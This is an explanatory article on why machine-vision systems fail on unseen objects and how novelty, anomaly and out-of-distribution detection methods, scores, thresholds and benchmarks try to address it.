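# Novelty and anomaly detection in machine vision: why systems fail on unseen objects and events

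## What counts as new to a vision system?

Novelty detection in machine vision is the task of flagging images, or parts of images, that differ from the examples a system learned from. Its uses include factory inspection, medical imaging, video surveillance and self-driving cars. It is needed because most vision systems learn from a fixed set of images, and the camera eventually captures something that was not in that set.

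Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, describes a research project that built software to count stream insects from photographs, because biologists use these counts to judge a stream's health. The software covered 54 categories of insect and was about 90% accurate. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up pebbles, leaves and trash. A simple estimate in 2011 put the error rate for telling the 54 categories from other insects at 20%. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier until someone solved this problem.

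The insect software was a closed-set recogniser: a trained system that can only answer with categories fixed before training.

### What the systems output

Three kinds of recogniser are common. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, an object detector draws boxes and labels each one, and a segmenter labels every pixel. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto illustrate all three with a picture of a dog, showing first the word "dog", then the word with a rectangle around the animal, then a dog-shaped patch of pixels. Some segmenters also separate individuals. Dive into Deep Learning's *Semantic Segmentation and the Dataset* explains that if a photograph shows two dogs, instance segmentation has to work out which dog each pixel belongs to, while semantic segmentation labels both as dog.

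All three usually work from a closed list of categories. MIT's *Object Recognition*, a textbook chapter, describes a classifier's output as a fixed-length row of numbers, one for each category. A classifier whose only categories are cat, chicken and dog cannot label an image as a sheep.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 200 pixels square contains 120,000 of them, three for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic and reduces them to a much shorter list of numbers called features, each of which measures how strongly some learned pattern is present. One network in Dietterich's lecture produces 384 features per image. Features rarely have simple names, but suppose for illustration that a network has only three, which respond to feathers, fur and pointed ears, and that a photograph of a chicken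 gives them the values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5.

The network then computes one raw score, or logit, for each category. It multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The logits in the table below come from a worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*; the features and weights are made up to fit them.

| Category | Weighted sum of the three features | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
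|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 1.0 + 2.0 × 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 |
| Dog | −0.5 × 2.0 + 1.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, produces the last two columns. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, here 13.09. In symbols, the probability of category *k* is exp(*l*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ), where *l* stands for a logit. The classifier's answer is "chicken", with a probability of 69%.

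Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known categories, so none is left for "something else". They also depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the table gives −9.0, −7.8 and −9.7 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. An image with very little evidence for any of the three animals can therefore produce the same 69% as an image with plenty.

(Some classifiers replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each category, which suits photographs that contain several things at once. Those probabilities need not sum to one, and all of them can be low.)

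### Kinds of novelty

The simplest kind of novelty is a new category. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) imagine a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars in daylight. When a bicycle appears, the system has no category for it. Researchers call this semantic shift. Night causes a different difficulty, because the system has a category for cars but was not trained on them in the dark. Researchers call this change of conditions covariate shift.

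The distinction matters because the system should respond differently in each case. No correct label exists for the bicycle, so the system ought to withhold one. "Car" is still the correct label at night, and most engineers would want the system to keep recognising cars in the dark. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore treat new categories as the main target for detection and new conditions as something a model should usually cope with. They allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where it can be safer for a model to refuse any picture that departs from its training data.

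Defects are a third kind of novelty. A scratched bottle is still a bottle, so Yang and colleagues class factory defects with changes of conditions. This is consistent but a little awkward, because an inspection system that had learned to ignore scratches would be useless. Unusual events are another kind. A car driving the wrong way along a motorway may look ordinary in any single frame of video, and so may the road. The event is unusual because of the car's direction, and whether a direction is unusual depends on the context.

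Whether something is new also depends on the list of categories, and people can find it hard to tell what the list covers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 photographs that earlier reviewers had been unable to match to any of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, originally labelled "electric ray". Trained annotators, using reverse image search and an AI model's description, agreed that 655 of the photographs showed something outside the list. Another 962 did belong to a listed category. The annotators could not settle on an answer for the remaining 980, more than a third of the total.

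### Additions, deletions and rearrangements

Novelty can also differ in how the scene has changed. In an addition, something is present that should not be, such as an unattended suitcase on a station platform. In a deletion, something expected is missing and the background shows in its place. If a fire extinguisher is gone from its bracket in a corridor, for example, the camera records the painted wall behind it. In a rearrangement, everything is present but some of it is in the wrong place, as when the knife and fork are swapped in a table setting.

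These differ in what a system needs to detect them. The suitcase is visible in the image, so a system can compare its pixels with what it learned. The bare wall behind the missing extinguisher looks like every other bare wall in the building, so a system has to know that an extinguisher should be there. Factory-inspection research similarly distinguishes structural anomalies, such as scratches, from logical anomalies, in which familiar parts appear in the wrong number, place or combination.

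### Four names for overlapping problems

Researchers use several names for this problem, but not consistently. The table gives each name's usual meaning, mostly as Yang and colleagues define it.

| Name | What it should flag | Must it also name the known categories? | A typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Any departure from a defined normal, defects included | No | Learn from intact products, flag damaged ones |
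| Novelty detection | Categories absent from training | No | Learn six handwritten digits, flag the other four |
| Open-set recognition | Categories absent from training | Yes | The same digits, but also say which of the six a known digit is |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Inputs from a different source or category than the training data | Usually | Learn ten kinds of object from small photographs, flag pictures of house numbers |

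Anomaly detection and novelty detection differ partly in attitude. People who speak of anomalies tend to have faults or fraud in mind, whereas those who speak of novelty treat the unfamiliar item as something worth learning from. Mathematically, the problems overlap. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes novelty detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with just one known category. Definitions of anomaly detection also vary. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) links it only to covariate shift, while Yang and colleagues also include new categories.

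Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ mainly in how researchers build their tests. They hold back some categories from a single dataset to test the first, and typically bring in a second dataset to test the other. Dietterich points out that using a second dataset usually makes novelty easier to detect, because its pictures differ throughout in style and subject, and that this situation seldom arises in practice. For example, a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive a photograph of a shirt, but an insect sorter will certainly receive new kinds of insects.

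Models that learn from images and text together have changed the meaning of "new" again. CLIP, for example, learned from an enormous number of captioned pictures and can sort images into whatever categories a user types in. Its training data covers so much that "absent from training" is no longer a useful definition. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, report that for CLIP researchers now count an image as out-of-distribution when it matches none of the names the user supplied, so a picture of a sheep is new if the user typed only "cat" and "dog".

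### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most novelty and anomaly detectors produce a novelty score, a number meant to be higher the less an image resembles the training data. An operator picks a threshold, and every image that scores above it sets off an alarm. The detection rate is the share of novel images that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

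To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random novel image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Suppose two novel images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The novel image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

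An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which images the test counted as new. Wang and colleagues applied the same scoring method, based on the largest logit, to two kinds of test. Its AUROC averaged 94.4% when the unfamiliar images came from other datasets and 90.3% when they came from held-back categories. On the hardest of the held-back sets, it was 81.3%.

Dietterich considers another measure more relevant to safety, the false alarm rate at 95% detection. This is the share of ordinary images flagged as novel when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the novel ones. Many papers report a figure with nearly the same name that reverses the roles of known and novel images. Rozumnyi and colleagues, for example, set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the known images, and report the share of unknown images it also accepts. On their 655 difficult photographs, the best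 result with a conventionally trained classifier was 64.4%, and no combination of model and scoring method they tried got below 51%. The best of these systems therefore caught less than half of the novel images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

### When novelty is rare

Even a far better detector than that can produce mostly false alarms when novel images are rare. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel images with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 novel ones, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

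*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the general formula for the share of correct alarms, π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*), to detectors of AI-generated images. Here π is the share of images that are novel, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Improvement would have to come from fewer false alarms, because raising detection from 95% to 100% would leave the share of correct alarms at about 2%. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. AUROC does not reflect this problem, since it does not depend on how rare the novel images are.

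Computer security has long had the same problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that software for detecting network intrusions needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem remained. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, which assumes that 1 image in 100 is synthetic, only 13% of the alerts from a combination of detectors were correct, compared with 57% for a single detector with far fewer false alarms.

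False alarms also waste money and staff time on needless checks, reduce trust in the system, and may lead people to ignore real alarms, according to *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). In the example of 1 novel image in 1,000, the person watching the screen would see about 53 false alarms for every real one.

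## Why does a trained system give no useful answer for an unseen object?

A closed-set recogniser usually fails on an unfamiliar object by either giving it the name of something else or reporting nothing. A classifier can only misname the object, because it has to label every image. An object detector can make either error, because it also selects which parts of the image to draw boxes around. Wrong names come mostly from the way networks turn features into answers, while missed objects come mostly from the way people label training images.

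### Forced choice

Softmax divides 100% among the known categories, so the highest probability can never fall below an equal share. A classifier that knows only cats, chickens and dogs must give one of them at least 33% when the picture shows a sheep. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult say this forced choice is why people can easily make images that look like nothing at all but that a network labels with high confidence.

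If a classifier gave every class the same probability, an operator could take that as a sign that the image was new. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured how close ordinary classifiers come to doing this. They trained networks on four standard collections of small images and recorded the average confidence, where confidence means the highest probability a network gives to any class for an image.

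| Training images | Confidence on new images of the same kinds | Confidence on unfamiliar images | Confidence on blurred random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 82% (handwritten letters) | 46% |
| House numbers | 98% | 73% (animals and vehicles) | 72% |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 95% | 76% (a hundred other kinds of thing) | 83% |
| A hundred kinds of thing | 75% | 56% (animals and vehicles) | 61% |

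Confidence split equally among the classes would be 10% for the first three networks and 1% for the last. Confidence drops on unfamiliar images, and many of the rejection scores in the next section rely on that drop, but confidence stays far above an equal share. The animal-and-vehicle network was more confident about noise than about photographs of other objects.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) argue in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that adding a "none of these" category is not a viable remedy. It is unclear whether the category should cover every possible grid of pixels or only natural photographs. Either way, a finite set of examples cannot represent everything else in the world, and a network would have to be much more complex to learn such a varied category.

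Some classifiers replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so they can answer "no" to every class. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) points out that these classifiers still tend to accept unfamiliar objects with confidence, because training places no outer limit on the region of inputs that get a "yes".

### Why confidence can rise with distance from the training data

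Hein and colleagues proved that a very common type of network becomes more confident as an input gets further from anything in its training data. These networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers alone. If you take almost any input and multiply all its numbers by a larger and larger factor, the network's confidence in some category approaches 100%.

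1. Each ReLU is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output equals its input). As long as no unit switches, the whole network reduces to weighted sums plus constants, and every logit changes along a straight line as the input changes.
2. A network has a finite number of units, so it has a finite number of on-off patterns. Each pattern holds within a region of the space of inputs, and these regions have flat sides and no dents.
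3. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a region without dents cannot re-enter it. The input therefore crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one for good.
4. In that last region, the logit of category *k* is α*s*ₖ + *a*ₖ, where *s*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed numbers. Barring an exact tie, one category has the largest *s*, and its lead over every other category keeps growing with α.
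5. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. As the lead grows without limit, the leading category's probability approaches 100%.

The chicken example from the previous section shows the effect on a small scale. Doubling the image's three features doubles the logits and raises the probability of "chicken" from 69% to 90%, without making the image any more like a chicken. Multiplying the features by five raises the probability to 99.7%.

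A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ*d*²), where *d* is the distance from the input to a stored training example and γ is a constant. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits, and therefore the probabilities, are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and called obtaining the same guarantee for a class of neural networks an important open problem.

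The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a real image can't be multiplied by an ever larger factor. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much it matters. Starting from images of random noise, they looked for the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for the digit network and between 8 and 28 for the other three. They then forced the pixels back into the legal range, and at least 98.7% of the images still produced confidence above 95%. The problem therefore occurs among valid images, though these images are nothing like what a camera would record.

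They also tried to fix the problem by penalising confidence on noise during training. This cut the animal-and-vehicle network's confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, which is what it would be if split equally among the network's ten categories. But its confidence on photographs of a hundred other kinds of thing stayed at 76%.

That last figure matters more in practice, because most unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones much more than they resemble noise. The theorem doesn't explain why a network mistakes a horse for a cat. *Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such mistakes happen because training rewards whatever features best separate the known categories from each other, and these may not be enough to define any of them. If the categories include "person" and "cat", the number of legs is a useful way to tell them apart, so the network classifies a four-legged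 horse as a cat. In the paper's tests, the unknown objects that a detector mistook for known ones activated these separating features strongly, much as real members of the known categories did.

### How detectors learn to ignore things

Object detectors also misname unseen objects. Dhamija and colleagues gave a picture of elephants to Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that had learned 20 categories that did not include elephants. It reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93.

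But a detector also has to reject most of the image, which is why it can report nothing for an unseen object. People label the training photographs by drawing boxes around objects from an agreed list, which has 20 categories in Pascal VOC and 80 in the larger COCO. During training, the detector proposes many regions of each photograph, and the training software compares them with the boxes. The correct answer is "sheep" for a region that overlaps a labelled sheep and "background" for a region that overlaps no box. If zebras are not on the list, a zebra standing next to the sheep counts as background, like the grass and sky, and every such photograph trains the detector to ignore zebras. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, see this as the main reason why methods for rejecting unknown images don't carry over easily to detectors.

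This training is far from complete because no collection contains every kind of object. Dhamija and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects that never appeared in training. They note that Faster R-CNN has an explicit background output, but it tends to give background a higher probability than the correct category, even for known objects. Evaluations therefore ignore the background output and consider each category's score by itself, so the elephant is still detected as a cow. Detectors in the YOLO family first compute an "objectness" score, which is supposed to show whether a region contains a known object, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it is also high for many unknown objects.

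In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed both failures when they tested a detector trained on 20 categories on 15,704 objects from 60 other categories. The detector drew no box around 32.7% of the objects and gave all the rest the name of a known category. For example, it labeled 66% of the trucks as cars.

The researchers then gave the detector an additional output, "not known", and trained it on every region without a labelled object. Mislabelling fell from 67.3% of the unknown objects to 0.4%, but the detector now found only 0.52% of them. Another 61.1% had a box correctly labelled "not known" but were missed because the detector keeps only its 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and patches of background displaced them. The median score for "not known" was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that background probably scores higher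 because a patch of sky resembles no known category, whereas a zebra looks much like a horse.

If that is right, the boxes with the lowest "not known" scores should be the most interesting. Reversing the ranking did recover 37.6% of the objects, and a purpose-built ranking recovered 43.5%. The purpose-built ranking scores each box by how closely it fits an object. It is trained only on boxes that overlap a labelled object well enough, so an unlabelled zebra in a training photograph no longer counts as an example of what to ignore.

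### Open-world detection

Joseph and colleagues named open-world object detection and introduced its usual test. An open-world detector has to label unfamiliar objects "unknown", then learn their names once a person supplies them, without forgetting the names it learned earlier. The test divides COCO's 80 categories into four groups of 20. The detector learns one group at a time, and objects from groups it hasn't learned yet count as unknown.

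The detector ORE starts from Faster R-CNN, whose first stage proposes regions likely to contain an object of any kind. ORE takes the highest-scoring proposals that overlap no labelled object and uses them as training examples of "unknown". This partly undoes the training that taught the detector to treat unlabelled objects as background. With 20 known categories, the standard Faster R-CNN labelled 13,396 unknown objects as known ones. ORE reduced this to 8,234, though it still labelled one giraffe as a horse.

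A detector should recognise unknown objects as well as avoid mislabelling them, and later work also reports unknown recall. This is the share of unknown objects that the detector labels "unknown" and locates accurately enough. The overlap between its box and the correct one must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table shows ORE and six of its successors, with figures from Lv and colleagues for all but NEST.

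| Detector | Year | Unknown recall, 20 known categories | 40 known | 60 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 2021 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| OW-DETR | 2022 | 7.5% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| PROB | 2023 | 19.4% | 17.4% | 19.6% |
| OrthogonalDet | 2024 | 24.6% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| CROWD | 2025 | 42.9% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| IPOW | 2026 | 50.1% | 41.9% | 46.3% |
| NEST | 2026 | 43.5% | 31.0% | 36.4% |

Recall of unknown objects has risen tenfold in five years, but the best detector, IPOW, by Lv and colleagues, still misses about half of them. Besides the features that separate known categories, IPOW uses features that several categories share, such as having wheels or four legs. An unfamiliar object often has some of these shared features even when it matches no known category. Adding them raised recall from 23.3% to 45.4%, by far the largest gain from any part of the design.

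These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would perform in real use. Recall doesn't penalise false alarms, so a detector can improve it by drawing many boxes labelled "unknown". Lv and colleagues limit this by allowing at most 100 boxes per image, which is still a lot. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of NEST's advantage to using more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects, although NEST also found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many objects as its rivals when each used the same number of boxes for unknowns.

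The unknown objects in these tests may also be too easy. Many of their categories appear in the training photographs without labels, and ORE's method of collecting examples depends on that. Lv and colleagues argue that the world contains far more objects that never appear in training, and that this method cannot work for them. When the test holds back whole families of categories, so that fewer of the known categories are related to the unknown ones, IPOW's recall with the first group of categories falls from 50.1% to 34.7%. On aerial photographs it is 19.9%.

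### Does a much larger vocabulary solve the problem?

If a system fails on unseen objects because its list of categories is short, a very long list might solve the problem. Open-vocabulary detectors come close to having one. Like CLIP, they learn from captioned images and take their categories from a text prompt. One part of the detector turns each name in the prompt into a list of numbers, and another turns each region of the image into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the name fits the region. At test time, the detector calculates how similar each region's list is to each name's list (usually as the cosine of the angle between them) and returns the regions that match a name well.

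Such a detector can find a zebra without any labelled zebra boxes in its training data, but only if someone types "zebra". If the prompt is "car, person, bicycle", a mattress on the road matches none of the words and gets no box. In *YOLO-UniOW*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) regard this as the basic limitation of the approach, because no one can list unanticipated objects in advance.

A system can also find an object but give it the wrong name. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) tested SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a prompt names, on 134,565 objects in driving scenes. SAM3 covered 93.5% of the buses and 90.6% of the cars, but did less well on small or rare objects. It outlined one in five construction vehicles under the wrong name, usually "truck".

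Typing in every name one can think of doesn't work well either. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found that Grounding DINO, a popular open-vocabulary detector, broke down when the prompt contained all 80 categories in the test. It did much better with only the three or four relevant to the picture, but choosing those requires knowing roughly what the picture shows. Some detectors need no prompt because they carry a built-in list. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) describes one, YOLOE, that looks for objects of any kind and then names each from a list of 4,585 tags, which is still a closed set.

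Prompting with a word that covers everything, such as "object", is more promising. Liu and colleagues found that this detects many things that a list of specific names misses, and they built a detector of unknown objects around it. They first adjusted the numbers that represent "object" by training on a large collection in which every labelled item counted as an object. This kind of prompt also returns familiar things such as cars and people. To exclude these, they trained another prompt, "unknown", on regions that matched "object" better than they matched any known name and did not overlap a labelled object.

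Detectors tend to respond less well to broad words than to specific ones. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) found that, on COCO photographs, replacing a category's name with that of its broader family lowered the detector Grounding DINO's score from 75.2 to 56.4 and that of another detector, OWLv2, from 78.7 to 29.9. Some of the drop probably comes from the scoring, which used the specific labels, so a detector prompted with "animal" when the label is "dog" may be penalized for correctly finding a sheep. But the large difference between the two detectors suggests that a broad prompt that works in one may fail in another. The wording of specific names matters too. For traffic lights, cars, sheep, people and cows, the choice between synonyms changed Grounding DINO's score by 37 to 49 points.

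People also disagree about what the word "object" covers. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) raises the question of whether a car's tyres are objects. A system meant to spot obstacles should report a loose tyre in the road, but boxes around the tyres on a car would be clutter. A generic prompt doesn't specify which tyres the detector should report.

Testing how these detectors handle something really new is also hard. Lv and colleagues argue that open-vocabulary models have in effect already seen the standard tests' "unknown" categories in their captioned training images, so a good result mainly shows that the training data was broad. That is no drawback for a user who just wants the zebra found, but a fairer test needs objects that are unlikely to have captions anywhere.

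*Show, Don't Tell* (2026) comes closer to this. Sixteen people typed descriptions of pictured objects into a tool that ran Grounding DINO and a second open-vocabulary detector, with up to five tries per object. At least one description worked for 78.3% of the 507 objects. The figure was 57.0% for six kinds of construction-kit part chosen for their novelty. These people could see what they were looking for and rephrase failed prompts, advantages that a system working alone would not have.

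## How can a classifier be made to say it does not know?

An engineer can let a trained classifier reject images without changing the classifier. The features and logits it computes for each image are enough to calculate a novelty score. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports "unknown" instead of the classifier's answer. Most methods work this way, though some also retrain the network so that unfamiliar images stand out more.

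### Scores based on logits

The standard baseline uses the maximum softmax probability. The novelty score is 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of category *k*, so the chicken with a top probability of 69% scores 0.31. The method relies on the drop in confidence that Hein and colleagues measured on unfamiliar images.

However, softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, which can be informative. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommended using the negative of the largest logit, −maxₖ *l*ₖ, as the novelty score. Suppose two images produce the following logits for three categories.

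| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 2, 1 | 2, −4, −5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Maximum logit | 8 | 2 |
| Energy | −8.003 | −2.003 |

For both images, the top category's logit exceeds the other two by 6 and 7, so its softmax probability is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻⁶ + *e*⁻⁷), or 0.997. Because this probability is the same for both, no threshold on it can separate them. A rule that rejects any image whose maximum logit is below 5 accepts the first and rejects the second.

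The last row shows the energy score, −log Σₖ exp(*l*ₖ). The sum is the denominator of softmax, so energy measures the evidence for all the known categories together. When one logit is much larger than the rest, energy is almost exactly the maximum logit with its sign reversed. The two differ more when several logits are close to the maximum. For example, logits of 3, 3 and 3 have a maximum of 3 but an energy of −4.1, so an image that resembles several known categories scores as more familiar under energy than under the maximum logit.

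Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images have lower logits because they activate a network's features less strongly. Logits are weighted sums of features, so weak features usually give low logits. In the researchers' tests on small images, the maximum logit scored about one point of AUROC higher than the softmax probability.

OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult, creates an "unknown" category without training on any unknown images:

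1. For each category, average the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly, and measure how far each of these images lies from that average.
2. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances. For a new image, the curve gives a number *w*ₖ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the image lies too far out to be a plausible member of category *k*.
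3. Multiply each logit *l*ₖ by 1 − *w*ₖ, and give the total removed, Σₖ *w*ₖ*l*ₖ, to the new category.
4. Apply softmax to all the categories, including "unknown".

Take the logits 8, 2 and 1, and suppose *w* is 0.9 for the first category and zero for the others. The first logit shrinks to 0.8, "unknown" receives 7.2, and softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 99%. (The full method adjusts only the highest-ranking categories, and adjusts the lower ones among them less.)

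### Scores based on distance

Other scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much each feature normally varies. If φ is the image's list of features, μ꜀ the average list for category *c*, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together within categories, the squared distance is

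*d*꜀ = (φ − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ꜀),

and the novelty score is the smallest *d*꜀ over all categories. If the features vary independently, this just divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adds up the results. Suppose that the fur feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a category and the pointed-ears feature only 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 then adds 1 to the squared distance if it is in fur, but 25 if it is in pointed ears.

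A newer version, Mahalanobis++, first scales each feature vector to length 1. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that this raised the AUROC on one common network from 74% to 95% for images very different from the training data. The gain is surprising because the scaling discards the features' overall strength, which the maximum logit is supposed to benefit from.

Mahalanobis distance treats each category as a single cloud of points, with the same shape for every category. The nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption by measuring the distance in feature space from the image to its *k*-th closest training image. The intuition, according to *MARVEL* (2026), is that known images should lie close to earlier ones and unknown images should be more isolated. Using the *k*-th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. However,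 the system has to store features from the training images and search them for each new image.

### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. Besides the labelled images, training includes a collection of images from outside the known categories, and rewards the network for dividing its probability equally when it sees them. For a labelled image with correct category *y*, and an outlier whose probabilities are *q*ₖ, training minimises

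−log *p*ᵧ − λ (1/*K*) Σₖ log *q*ₖ,

where *K* is the number of categories and λ sets how much the outliers count. With three categories, the outlier part is smallest, at 1.10, when each gets a third. The chicken example's probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10% would give 1.41. After training, any of the earlier scores can do the rejecting.

Outlier exposure resembles the "none of these" category that Shafaei and colleagues rejected, and it has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that it scored almost perfectly on the standard tests with small images but did poorly on large ones. They attribute much of the early success to training outliers that resembled the test images.

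Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the same pattern in *OpenOOD v1.5*, using a network trained to recognize 100 categories of small images. Outlier exposure scored 88% on unknown images that included some similar to its training outliers, about 7 points more than the maximum logit. On digits, textures and scenes it scored 81%, and several methods that used no outliers did better. The researchers did not test outlier exposure with all 1,000 ImageNet categories, because they could hardly find outliers that did not overlap with the test images.

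### Scores from image-text models

Most of these scores also work for CLIP and similar models, with the similarity between an image and a category name in place of a logit. *NegRefine* (2025) describes the usual set-up, which puts each name into a sentence such as "This is a dog" before comparing it with the image. The basic score, maximum concept matching, is the largest value of exp(*s*ₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ), where *s*ₖ is the cosine similarity between the image and name *k*. The constant τ, which Rozumnyi and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how sharply the score favours the best match.

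Softmax again forces a choice between the given labels. If a user types "cat" and "dog", and a picture of a sheep has a similarity of 0.25 to "cat" and 0.28 to "dog", the score for "dog" is 95%.

NegLabel adds names of things the user is not looking for. It scores an image by the known names' share of the total Σ exp(*s*/τ), which now includes the added names. If "sheep" is one of them and its similarity to the picture is 0.31, the combined share of "cat" and "dog" falls from 100% to 5%.

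The outcome then depends on which names the method adds. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several sources of names on their 655 difficult photographs. The figures are averages over eight image-text models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of known images.

| Additional names | Unknown images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words chosen for being unlike the known names | 74.6% |
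| 500 outlier categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% |
| 20 close relatives of each known category, from a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unknown objects | 13.8% |

The method in the last row is not a usable detector, because nobody would have those names in advance. Open-vocabulary detectors have the same limitation. The result still shows that the models can tell most of these objects apart from the known ones when given the right names. Names of close relatives work better here than dictionary words because the photographs mostly show close relatives of the known objects, such as a different breed of dog or a near-identical instrument.

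### Choosing a threshold

Nobody has a representative sample of unknown images, so engineers usually set the threshold using only known ones. They take known images that the classifier did not train on, score each for novelty, and pick the threshold that accepts 95% of them. With 1,000 images sorted from most to least novel, the threshold falls between the 50th and the 51st.

This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, but the detection rate depends on what appears in front of the camera. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a large network, EVA02-L, using whichever of 21 scores worked best on each test set. At a 5% false alarm rate, it rejected 98.8% of a set of plant photographs, 83.1% of a more varied set and only 35% of their own 655 photographs. Where novel images are rare, most alarms will be false even at a 5% rate, so an operator may need a stricter threshold, which will miss more novel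 images.

The 5% also holds only while new pictures of known categories look like the ones used to set the threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added blurred pictures, drawings and other unusual versions of the known categories to their tests. With a standard network, the softmax score's AUROC on the harder unknown images fell from 76% to 61%. A threshold set on clear photographs would therefore reject many pictures of dogs because they were blurred.

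### How the benchmarks are built

Before OpenOOD, researchers chose their own test images, often inconsistently. OpenOOD standardizes the known images, the unknown images and a separate set of unknown images for adjusting a method's settings. Its largest benchmark treats the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k as known, with 45,000 photographs for testing.

The unknown images form two groups. The "near" group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 photographs from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 photographs that people checked individually. The "far" group contains plants from the iNaturalist website, close-ups of textures, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O.

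Shin and Kim explain the difference in difficulty by the features that are typical of each category. If a network labels a patch of woven cloth "doormat", the cloth will probably activate few of the features typical of doormats. An unfamiliar breed of dog activates most of the features typical of the breed it resembles, so a score that measures overall familiarity hardly distinguishes the two. (Whether such scores detect novelty at all, or only the lack of something familiar, is a matter of dispute.)

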